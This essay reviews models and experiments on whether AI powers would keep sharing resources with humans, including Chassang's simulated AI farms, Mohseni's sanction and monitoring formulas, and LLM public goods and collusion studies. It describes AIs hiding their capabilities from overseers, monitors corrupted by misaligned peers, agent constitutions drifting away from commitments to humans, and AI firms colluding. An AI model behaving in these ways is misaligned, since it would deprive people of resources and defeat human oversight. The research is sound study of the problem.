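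Growth could also help humans by lowering the share they need. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, humans need a share of 0.2 when the resources they hold are five times as productive as before AI, and 0.05 when they are twenty times as productive. At 0.05, the condition holds for θ = 0.9 even if humans can do no damage. But people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far. Once θ reaches 1, humans have to rely on γ alone.

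Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that humans will get what they need, because the result also depends on bargaining power. If a conflict would leave humans 30 percent worse off than before AI, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them just over 70 percent of their former welfare. It would offer more only if humans would otherwise stop working.

Competition among AIs could improve the offer, but only up to 1 − θ, which is all that human help is worth to them. In the example, that is 0.1, half of what humans need. If several groups of humans can supply the same labour, an AI can also make them compete with each other, so only people who control something it can't get elsewhere have much leverage. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. If new kinds of work for humans keep appearing, trade could protect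 humans for much longer.

In effect, Assadi argues that γ will stay high even when humans are harmless, because an AI that robbed them would lose the trust of other AIs. Mohseni accepts that institutions can protect humans by making AIs lose from conflict, as long as the loss stays large relative to what the AI can produce. The direct damage humans can do may become trivial as AIs grow, but the value of trade among AIs would grow with them. If a fully independent AI would lose 5 percent of its output through lost trust by robbing humans, it would do better to let them keep any share below 5 percent. If other AIs cared no more about the robbery than people care about taking a hen's eggs, γ would be zero and the AI would have no reason to leave humans anything.

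A law could protect humans after they had lost all leverage, but only if something still made AIs obey it. Mohseni argues that either another AI would have to enforce the law, in which case humans' protection depends on that AI's attitude to them, or each AI would need an internal constraint, which is a form of alignment. Even AIs that care about humans may not last unless someone reliably punishes less caring rivals, because caring AIs give up resources that those rivals keep.

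## AI agents that punish one another: two models

AIs that care about humans could do this punishing themselves, by refusing to deal with AIs that don't. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) examines whether such refusals would keep a population of AI agents generous to humans over many generations. In the model, AI agents do all the productive work and decide who gets what they produce. Humans write the agents' initial principles but have no control after that. Because humans have nothing to sell and cannot fight back, they have no leverage, in Mohseni's terms, and receive only what the agents choose to give them.

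### The farming game

Half of the farms in Chassang's model grow barley and half grow hops, and it takes both to make beer. An AI agent runs each farm according to a constitution, a short list of written principles. In every round, each farm plants a crop and then meets a random farm of the other kind. The two make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the others compete to replace them, each with a chance proportional to the beer it invested. A new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that won the spot.

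If everyone trades with everyone, generosity cannot last. Suppose half of the farms send half their beer to humans and the rest send nothing. Each selfish farm invests twice as much as a generous one, so it wins twice as many new farms. If new farms replace all the old ones each generation, selfish farms outnumber generous ones by 2 to 1 after one generation, 4 to 1 after two and 1,024 to 1 after ten.

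However, a farm that nobody trades with makes no beer and cannot expand. Generous farms can therefore hold back selfish ones by refusing to trade with them, although a farm that refuses also gets no beer that round.

Refusing to trade matters in Chassang's model only because it stops selfish farms from multiplying. The agents follow the principles they inherited and do not look ahead, whereas an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma keeps the rules because it expects punishment. In principle, refusing to trade could therefore restrain even an agent that no threat would deter.

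Chassang notes that the problem is harder than the one human societies faced. A human group whose members help one another may outgrow other groups, and that growth can make up for the effort of punishing members who don't help. Gifts to humans don't help the AI population grow, so a group of generous AIs grows more slowly than a group of selfish ones.

### Why a finite chain of rules unravels

A population is evolutionarily stable if a few agents of a different type cannot invade it. Chassang tests for this by adding a few mutants (farms with different principles) and checking whether the population returns to its original state.

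Consider a population in which every farm follows three rules:

- **Rule 0:** send half of your beer to humans.
- **Rule 1:** trade only with farms that follow rule 0.
- **Rule 2:** trade only with farms that follow rule 1.

Nobody checks whether a farm follows rule 2, because that would take a rule 3. A farm that drops rule 2 therefore keeps all its partners and may gain some that it would otherwise have refused. Once no farm follows rule 2, a farm can drop rule 1 just as safely. Once no farm follows rule 1, a farm can drop rule 0 and keep all its beer without losing any partners. Adding more rules only makes the chain longer. Chassang proves that no population relying on such a chain can be evolutionarily stable while humans receive anything.

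This is second-order free riding again, though here the free riders may gain nothing at first. As long as every farm still follows rule 1, farms with and without rule 2 trade with the same partners and grow equally fast. This is unstable by Chassang's test, because nothing brings rule 2 back once some farms have lost it. The early stages could be slow and depend on chance, but the last stage is fast because a farm that drops rule 0 doubles its investment.

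An entirely selfish population, by contrast, is stable. A lone generous farm invests half as much as its selfish neighbours if it trades with them, and makes no beer if it refuses to.

### A rule that covers itself

The chain unravels because nobody enforces its top rule. Chassang adds a rule that refers to itself, so the chain no longer has a top. Under this rule, a farm trades only with farms whose principles, including this rule, are at least as strict as its own. Chassang calls farms with the full set of rules altruistic norm enforcers. A farm that drops any of the rules, including the one about other farms' rules, loses all the altruistic norm enforcers as trading partners.

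A few mutants then cannot spread. Let ε be the fraction of farms that are selfish, and suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to humans. A selfish farm can trade only when it meets another selfish farm, which happens with probability ε, and it then invests everything. Its average investment is ε. A norm enforcer meets another norm enforcer with probability 1 − ε and invests half, so its average investment is 0.5(1 − ε). Norm enforcers grow faster as long as

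0.5(1 − ε) > ε,

which means that ε must be below one third. For any share s, the tipping point is (1 − s)/(2 − s). If norm enforcers give away only a tenth of their beer, it rises to 47 percent. It stays below half for any positive s, because norm enforcers always start with the handicap of their gifts.

Aumann's answer to second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, was to punish anyone who fails to punish. Norm enforcers do this without finding out who failed to punish an offence, because they can read one another's constitutions before they trade.

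### Repeated mutation

A population that resists a few mutants once may still collapse if mutants keep appearing. In a finite population, several selfish farms might appear close together and, by luck, pass the tipping point. Chassang therefore calculates how much of the time each type would prevail in a population of N farms if mutations were rare but never stopped, and were equally likely in either direction.

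Suppose that farms die and get replaced one at a time, and that k of the N farms are selfish. The number of selfish farms is then

(1 − s)(N − k)/k

times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. With s = 0.5 and N = 10, a single selfish farm faces odds of 4.5 to 1 against it. With four selfish farms, the number is already more likely to rise than to fall.

Multiplying these odds along the way gives the chance that a single mutant's descendants eventually take over. For one selfish farm among norm enforcers it is 1/(2 − s)^(N−1), which is 1/1.5⁹ or about 2.6 percent. For one norm enforcer among selfish farms it is ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1), which is 1/3⁹ or one in 19,683. Selfishness can therefore take over far more easily than it can be driven out. In the long run, the share of time that the population consists of norm enforcers is

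(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the numerator is 0.5⁹ = 1/512, and the fraction is 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. The population is selfish the remaining 99.8 percent of the time.

Farms spend more time as norm enforcers when the gifts are smaller. If norm enforcers give away a tenth of their beer instead of half, ten farms spend 28 percent of the time as norm enforcers. With a hundred farms, the figure falls to 0.003 percent, and it rises to 27 percent only if the gift shrinks to 1 percent of their beer.

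The formula gives the division of time in the long run, but not how soon the first collapse comes. With s = 0.5 and a hundred farms, one selfish mutant has about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. If such mutants were rare, the norm might outlast any period that humans care about. A quick collapse requires frequent mutation. Suppose that each generation replaces every farm and that some fraction of norm enforcers then turn selfish, with none turning back. If that fraction is 10 percent, selfish farms level off at about 17 percent of the population, but if it is 15 percent, they pass the tipping point of one third in the fifth generation and take over.

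An older model of punishing non-punishers had a similar weakness, which became known only after almost twenty years. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 agents. Each could defect to gain 3 points, which made every other agent lose 1. Another agent that saw the defection could give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. With only this rule, cooperation tended to break down. Axelrod then let agents give up 2 points to make someone who had ignored a defection lose 9 as well. Cooperation held in all five runs of 100 generations each.

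Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Cooperation was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When punishment works well, agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see them. An agent that sees such a defection can safely ignore it, since nobody is likely to notice its failure to punish. Agents that don't punish then gain a small advantage, and the willingness to punish declines until defection is advantageous again.

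Galan and Izquierdo also found that cooperation collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth. Raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 made cooperation last in almost every run, because more agents defected openly, which gave the others more chances to catch those who failed to punish. A long peace among AI powers could therefore weaken the threat of punishment that maintains it, because nobody could tell which of them would still punish a defector. Chassang's farms avoid this problem only because each can read the other's constitution even when nobody has defected.

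### Enforcers that wait until they are numerous

Norm enforcers are at their weakest when they are few. They go on giving away beer and turn away most of the farms they meet, so they have almost no chance of recovering. Chassang proposes pragmatic norm enforcers, which behave like selfish farms when they are in a minority and like norm enforcers when they are in a large majority. With the thresholds that Chassang uses for one set of calculations, they act as follows:

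| Pragmatic farms in the population | Whom they trade with | What they send to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 percent | Everyone | Nothing |
| 50 to 85 percent | One another | Nothing |
| 85 to 95 percent | One another | A share that rises from nothing to half |
| Above 95 percent | One another | Half |

Pragmatic farms never grow more slowly than selfish ones under this rule. When pragmatic farms are a minority, both types trade with everyone and invest everything. When they make up 60 percent of the population, they find partners 60 percent of the time, while selfish farms find them only 40 percent of the time. At 90 percent, pragmatic farms send a quarter of their beer to humans and still invest an average of 0.675, compared with 0.1 for selfish farms.

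For this to work, sharing must not begin until pragmatic farms make up at least 1/(2 − s) of the population, where s is now the largest share they give. With s = 0.5, that is two thirds. Chassang proves that the population then consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half of the time, if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. With ten farms and the thresholds in the table, pragmatic farms make up the whole population about 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for norm enforcers that never adjust.

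This flexibility is hard on humans. If a fifth of the farms turn selfish, the rest stop sending beer until the selfish share falls below 15 percent, and they don't go back to giving half until it falls to 5 percent. That may be the best policy for humans in the long run, but they still need food while the farms are withholding beer.

The choice of thresholds would matter even more in a world of four AI powers. If one turned selfish, the other three would make up 75 percent of the population, and humans would get nothing under the rule in the table. But sharing could safely begin at two thirds. If the same arithmetic applied to so few agents, the three could keep giving half of their output and still grow faster than the fourth, with an average investment of 0.375 against 0.25. If two powers turned selfish, the other two could not safely give anything.

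A conditional rule also gives agents an excuse to stop. An AI power that wanted to stop supporting humans could report that too many others had already stopped, and if its rivals believed the report, they would stop as well. This problem doesn't arise in Chassang's calculations because they assume that every pragmatic farm knows exactly how many others there are.

### The simulation

Chassang then let a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and each constitution had ten runs. All farms in a run began with the same constitution. Every constitution told farms to return at least half of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Altruists had no other principles. Altruistic enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to returning at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers applied the same rule and also refused partners that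 did not select their own partners in the same way.

The pragmatic constitution was milder than the one in the theory. Under it, farms were to return half of their beer if their trading partner had committed to sharing and 30 percent if not. Farms also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If that share was above 40 percent, they were to apply all their trading restrictions, and if it was below, they were to require only that a partner return something.

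Constitutions changed in two ways. In each round, each farm had a 25 percent chance of getting a new principle, which the model wrote from scratch using only the farm's experience in that round. The model then revised the whole constitution, with instructions to keep existing principles and add useful observations, particularly about which seeds yielded most. A constitution could hold at most ten principles of 50 words each, and it was the farm's only memory. Nobody told the model to make farms more selfish. Chassang compares the process to a company whose charter mentions the public good but whose managers revise it every year with profits in mind.

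The averages over the ten runs were:

| | Altruists | Altruistic enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Units of beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Units of beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Meetings that led to trade | 99.1% | 91.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

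Enforcement clearly helped humans, who got 44 percent more beer from altruistic enforcers than from altruists, even though the enforcers produced less. But the self-referring rule, which looked much better in theory, added almost nothing. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but they rejected so many partners that humans got practically the same amount of beer. If norm enforcers had produced as much as the altruists and still shared the same fraction of their own output, humans would have received about 4,540 units instead of 3,472. Pragmatic farms sent about a quarter more beer than either of the other two kinds of enforcer, a difference that just about reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

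No constitution stopped the decline. Every run began with farms that meant to give at least half, but even the pragmatic farms averaged a third. In the last twenty rounds, altruists, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers gave about 6 percent. Pragmatic farms gave more than the others throughout, but their share also fell. Farms rarely became openly selfish. Many constitutions still mentioned humans at the end, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes on seeds and growth.

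Farms also kept refusing trades after most of the sharing had stopped. So a society of AIs could keep boycotting, and causing losses, long after the boycotts had stopped helping humans.

Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and found the same order, with shares of 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 percent. Pragmatic farms also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one version of these runs norm enforcers did worse than altruistic enforcers, with 26.0 percent against 28.5. The evidence is therefore stronger for the advantage of pragmatic farms than for that of the self-referring rule.

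Only the pragmatic farms received a figure for humans' share every round, which may have reminded the model that humans mattered. Some of their success might therefore come from the figure rather than from waiting until they were numerous. Giving the other farms the same figure would show how much of the difference it explains.

The experiment's design also contributed to the speed of the decline. Chassang replaced 40 farms per round and chose a high rate of rewriting to keep the experiment short and cheap. A norm enforcer's principles on sharing and trade fill three of its ten available slots, so rewriting alone has a 7.5 percent chance of changing one of them each round, and a nearly 18 percent chance over the 2.5 rounds that an average farm lasts. Losing one principle need not make a farm selfish, but in the simple calculation above, a drift of 15 percent was enough to destroy the norm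 enforcers. AIs that revised their principles more rarely, or not at all, might keep a norm for much longer.

### Hidden principles and self-sufficient powers

The theory depends on every farm knowing exactly what principles its partner follows. Chassang points out that companies can publish such principles, as Anthropic does for its Claude models, but that it is much harder to check whether a model applies them in each decision. An AI could commit to giving 40 percent, pass every inspection and still give less. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their actions, but they would then need reliable records of past behaviour.

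Enforcement may fail even when others can observe AIs almost perfectly. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms buy machines that produce both consumer goods and more machines. Some machines have software that puts slightly too much output into making copies of themselves. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for these machines and use them less, so the machines disappear. If buyers can only judge the software from noisy signs of performance, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. This holds however accurate the signs are, as long as they are imperfect.

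This happens because the market's penalty shrinks faster than the advantage as the deviation gets smaller. Suppose a machine that diverts a fraction d of its output gains d in growth and loses 20d² because buyers sometimes notice. At d = 0.1, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it dies out. At d = 0.01, it gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads. Once most machines divert that much, a further small increase spreads in the same way. A penalty ten times as large would only make the steps smaller. In Ely and Szentes's model, erosion thus proceeds step by step without anyone planning it.

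Chassang's simulated enforcers allowed such a step. They aimed to return half of their beer but accepted any partner that promised at least 40 percent. A farm that moved from 50 to 40 percent could therefore invest a fifth more without losing any partners. Some tolerance is hard to avoid, because farms lose even more trade if they reject every partner that falls slightly short.

Refusing to trade also punishes only those who need to trade. Chassang accepts that the approach cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. An AI power that grew its own barley and hops could ignore a boycott, and four powers that each controlled mines, factories and data centres could nearly do the same. Chassang replies that a few companies may supply the underlying models while many separate agents use them, and that those agents could still depend on one another. That would help humans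 only if the agents could refuse to trade even when the companies supplying their models wanted them to.

The model has no central punisher. Chassang assumes that humans have no control and compares only ways agents could discipline one another, so the simulation can't show whether a top-level enforcer would have done better or worse. Experiments with central punishers test that more directly.

Chassang compares the model with a real incident in which AI agents used a shared message board to coordinate misconduct. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The comparison is loose, because whole agents multiply in the model, while ideas spread in the incident.

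Chassang's practical advice, which draws on other fields, gives humans a larger role than the model does. Experience with antibiotics suggests that weak safeguards can do more harm than good, because agents that meet them without being contained learn how to get around them. It also suggests holding some of the most capable models in reserve, so that other agents cannot adapt to them before humans need them for monitoring and intervention. Chassang also draws on the study of insurgencies to argue that, because no central monitor can watch every interaction, developers should train ordinary agents to recognise and report misbehaviour in others. Agents would then detect much of the misbehaviour, but somebody would still have to act on their reports.

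### How large a sanction has to be

Mohseni asks how strong punishment must be to keep AIs generous, regardless of who carries it out. As in the farming game, the more a variant of an AI keeps for itself, the faster it spreads. Aligned variants give a share x of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones give nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. This sanction could be a fine, a developer's decision to retire a model, or customers' decision to stop using it.

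Per unit of resources, an aligned variant keeps 1 − x and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore invade if and only if

σq < x.

If aligned variants leave humans 10 percent and misaligned variants lose half their resources when detected, monitors must catch at least 20 percent of misaligned variants to keep them out. If aligned variants leave humans 40 percent, monitors must catch at least 80 percent. A modest share for humans in a rich world is therefore easier to protect than a large one, because it requires weaker enforcement.

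Detection becomes harder if the monitors come from the population they are watching. Misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned variants, so detection falls as misalignment spreads. Let z be the share of variants that are misaligned and q₀ the probability of detection when all monitors are aligned. Then q = q₀(1 − z), and setting σq equal to x gives the tipping point

z† = 1 − x/(σq₀).

Suppose that x is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.4. The expected sanction starts at 0.2, twice the required 0.1, and the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If q₀ falls to 0.25, the expected sanction starts at 0.125 and the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.125 = 0.2.

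A population with 30 percent misaligned variants would recover in the first case and collapse in the second. It could move from the first case to the second just because AIs got better at hiding what they do, even if no variant became less aligned. Mohseni expects detection to get worse for a related reason. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs would have a reason to hide their abilities whether or not they were aligned, so humans would not know which ones to watch most closely.

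### The case for outside monitors

The tipping point exists only because misalignment corrupts the monitors. If the monitors come from outside the population and detection stays at 0.25, the expected sanction is 0.125 no matter how many variants are misaligned. Misaligned variants then keep 0.875 of their resources and aligned ones keep 0.9, so misaligned variants decline even if they start at 90 percent of the population. With monitors from inside the population, the same detection rate could not stop misaligned variants from spreading if they made up more than a fifth of it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population.

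Being outside makes recovery possible but not quick. If each generation's resources are proportional to what the previous generation kept, reducing misaligned variants from half of the population to 1 percent takes about 163 generations, or 39 with detection at 0.4.

It is less clear who could serve as an outside monitor. Humans could, but they may not be able to keep up with AIs. A separately built AI might keep up, but it would count as an outsider only if it did not share the cause of the others' misalignment. AI powers that watched one another would probably not count as outsiders when monitoring how humans are treated, because each could grow faster by giving humans less.

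The sanction in Mohseni's formula also reduces only the offender's resources. Suppose monitoring takes 2 percent of an aligned variant's resources. Variants that leave humans their 10 percent but don't monitor then keep 0.9, while those that do both keep 0.88. Second-order free riding would then gradually weaken detection, as it does Chassang's finite chain. An outside monitor with its own funding would avoid this problem because it would not have to compete with the AIs it watches.

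Without sanctions, a few very generous AIs would not be enough to protect humans. Mohseni considers several AIs that all care about humans to some degree. Each benefits from what the others give, so each would rather leave the giving to them. An AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given everything it has, so the most caring AIs stop growing while the rest expand. If even one AI with resources cares too little, humans eventually receive at most just enough to be as well off as they were before AI.

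Faster selection among AI variants shortens how long humans benefit. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, AI grows steadily more capable and independent, and the most aligned variants monitor the rest. If the mix of variants never changes, humans become worse off than they were before AI about 75 percent of the way along this path. Under slow, medium and fast selection, this happens at 68, 49 and 29 percent. The figures depend on the chosen parameters, but they suggest that limiting how quickly AI variants can replace one another would give humans more time.

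### Who decides which AIs multiply

Both models assume that AIs spread at the expense of others that keep fewer resources. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two ways AIs might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, humans decide which AIs reproduce, as they do with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, AIs reproduce on their own and the environment determines which ones spread. Chassang's farms are an ecosystem scenario. AI development today is closer to breeding, since companies choose which models to build on and which to retire.

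In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry defends a more optimistic view of AI evolution that he developed with Simon Friederich. They argue that AI development resembles domestication, in which breeders can select for docility, so even a competitive market need not favour selfish AIs. This argument fits Mohseni's formula, because a developer that retires misaligned models is sanctioning them. If developers reliably notice misalignment and care about it, σq is high and misaligned variants stay rare.

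But breeders select for what they themselves want. A firm or state that competes with three others has a much stronger reason to retire an AI that disobeys it than one that obeys it but gives the public nothing. Each firm or state might end up with obedient AIs while humans as a whole received less and less.

The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". A body with that authority would be a top-level enforcer, but only for the copying of AIs. Like Bostrom's tax, its control would have to cover all four powers.

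## Experiments on punishment by peers and by a central body

Experiments, first on people and more recently on language models, have tested both punishment by peers and punishment by one body on everyone's behalf.

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays each player 0.4 tokens, including players who contributed nothing. Each contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens in total but returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

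When the rules allow punishment, players see what everyone contributed and can then spend tokens to punish others. Each token spent takes three from its target. If the three contributors each spend two tokens to punish the free rider, it loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. The punishers end with 22 each.

### People who punish one another

In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) ran this game with 240 students, reshuffling the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishing a free rider could therefore improve only other people's later rounds, so a purely selfish player would never do it. Yet 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once, and in about three quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. More than three quarters of the students contributed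 at least 15 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. In an earlier paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter trace such punishment to a strong aversion to being the "sucker", which an AI might not have.

People will also choose to live under sanctions, although not at first. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people, in seven populations of twelve, choose every round between two groups. One group had no sanctions, while members of the other could spend a token to take three from someone or to give someone one. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. Giberson (2006) reports in *Punish or Perish?* that many people avoided the sanctioning group at first, but almost everyone eventually moved there. In the final rounds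 it held 93 percent of the players, most of whom contributed nearly everything, and the free riders in the other group had hardly anyone left to exploit.

However, people sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves, while students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens. In some places, the punishment of cooperators cancelled the benefit of punishing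 free riders.

Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. A correlation across 16 places cannot establish the cause, but it suggests that peer punishment works best among people who already have good institutions, so it may not be a good replacement for them.

Peers can even enforce a harmful rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested groups of four in a game where every contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group. Contributions still rose when members could punish each other. Similarly, AI powers that came to see spending on humans as waste might punish whichever of them spent the most on it.

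### Paying into a common fund

A group can also pay somebody else to punish. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), a mathematical model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, compares peer punishment with punishment paid for by a common fund. Players who support the fund pay a fee before each round, without knowing whether anyone will free ride, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Players tend to imitate whoever does well, so successful strategies spread.

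Suppose the fee is 0.5 per round and a peer punisher loses 1 each time it punishes. If one round in ten contains a free rider, peer punishers lose an average of 0.1 per round, while the fund's supporters lose 0.5. If nobody free rides, peer punishers lose nothing, but the fund's supporters still pay 0.5. Peer punishment therefore costs less as long as it keeps free riding rare.

Peer punishment can decay when nobody free rides for a long time, as it did in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, because nobody can tell who would still punish. A punishment fund avoids this problem because its fee is due even when nobody free rides, so everyone can see who has not paid.

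The fund also has to punish players who skip its fee, not just see who they are. If it punishes only players who don't contribute to the project, a player who skips the fee saves 0.5 every round. Others copy that player, and the fund runs out of money. If the fund also fines non-payers 1, a player who skips the fee saves 0.5 but loses 1. In the model, the fund therefore displaces peer punishment if it punishes non-payers too. Otherwise, peer punishment wins.

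Sigmund and colleagues also found that neither kind of punishment gets started unless players can stay out of the game for a small, safe income. Staying out is better than contributing to a group of free riders. Once most players have left, the free riders have few people to exploit, and a few cooperators who punish can start to spread. Humans who depend on AI systems for power and food would find it hard to stay out.

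Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between punishing defectors themselves and paying into a fund that punishes them. Most chose the fund if it also punished people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund, even though they had to pay for it when there was nobody to punish. In other experiments, peer punishment lasted better than the model predicts. Traulsen and colleagues describe the fund's supporters as trapping each other, because anyone who stops paying is punished by a fund the others still pay for. This makes the fund stable, and it would be just as stable if it began to punish the wrong people.

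Having a central body decide on punishment can also make it fairer. In a later paper, Fehr reports that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions.

### Language models that can punish one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment by Gürerk and his co-authors with language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, and each round they chose a group with or without sanctions. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributed or punished, each would earn 40. The table compares four of the nine model versions they tested with people:

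| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Almost none in the final rounds | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |

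The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cooperated less than Llama and GPT-4o, and o1-mini often wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have raised the average payoff to about 47.5, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round. The o3-mini results come from a single run, because the model was expensive to use.

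The successful models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards may be enough to keep willing agents cooperating, but the experiment does not show that rewards would restrain a determined free rider.

The runs took place between January and March 2025, and newer reasoning models don't all behave like o1-mini. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. All four of Anthropic's frontier models were between 69 and 71.5 percent. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability did. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that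 Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 always cooperated when doing so was in their own interest. These results concern cooperation without sanctions, so they don't show whether the newer models would pay to punish.

Punishment seems not to deter defection among small models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small models whose weights anyone can download play the four-player game. In four of the nine models with enough data, the option to punish lowered contributions in the final round, in one case by 53 percent of the tokens a player had. The models that spent most on punishment saw the largest falls. Several models already contributed almost everything without punishment, so punishment could do little to raise their contributions. The results may also be fragile, because one model's cooperation rate in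 a prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a similar failure. The option to punish raised final contributions by about twelve tokens among people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among models of various sizes. The models tended to punish higher contributors more, although one with 32 billion parameters mostly punished low contributors. The models hardly ever retaliated against whoever had punished them, so revenge doesn't explain their choice of targets.

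Preventing cheating may work better than punishing it. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to pursue only its own gain. Making a unit of one's own good costs 1, and consuming a unit of someone else's is worth 3. A trader that makes two units and swaps both gains 4, but it can instead accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds, gradually adding disruptive agents. In one arrangement, traders could pay to punish one another.

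A neutral mediator worked best. If both sides handed a trade over to it, it exchanged the goods itself, so neither could cheat. Even disruptive agents with prompts optimised for attack reduced the honest traders' gains by only 13.3 percent. Ng and Shen note that *CoopEval* (2026), which tested six families of models in four simpler games, also found mediation and binding contracts most effective. But a mediator protects only those who have something to trade, and it cannot stop an agent that takes things outside the market.

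### Language models under a central enforcer

Language models that write their own rules seem to favour central punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 separate runs discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. They never proposed that agents pay to punish one another.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a central enforcer makes. In each run, two AI-run firms sold the same two goods and repeatedly decided how much of each to produce. Even without instructions to collude, such firms often divide the market, so that each dominates one good and customers pay more. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms in a run used either the same model or different ones.

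Some firms had no rule against collusion, and others had a written ban in their instructions. For a third set, a program watched the public market data and punished signs of collusion. It began with a warning, then fined a firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort it removed the firm from the market for several rounds. Firms could work their way back to good standing. The results over 90 runs of each kind were:

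| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion for every model and every pair of models. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but removed a firm only 12 times.

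Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with the condition

pS ≥ Δπ,

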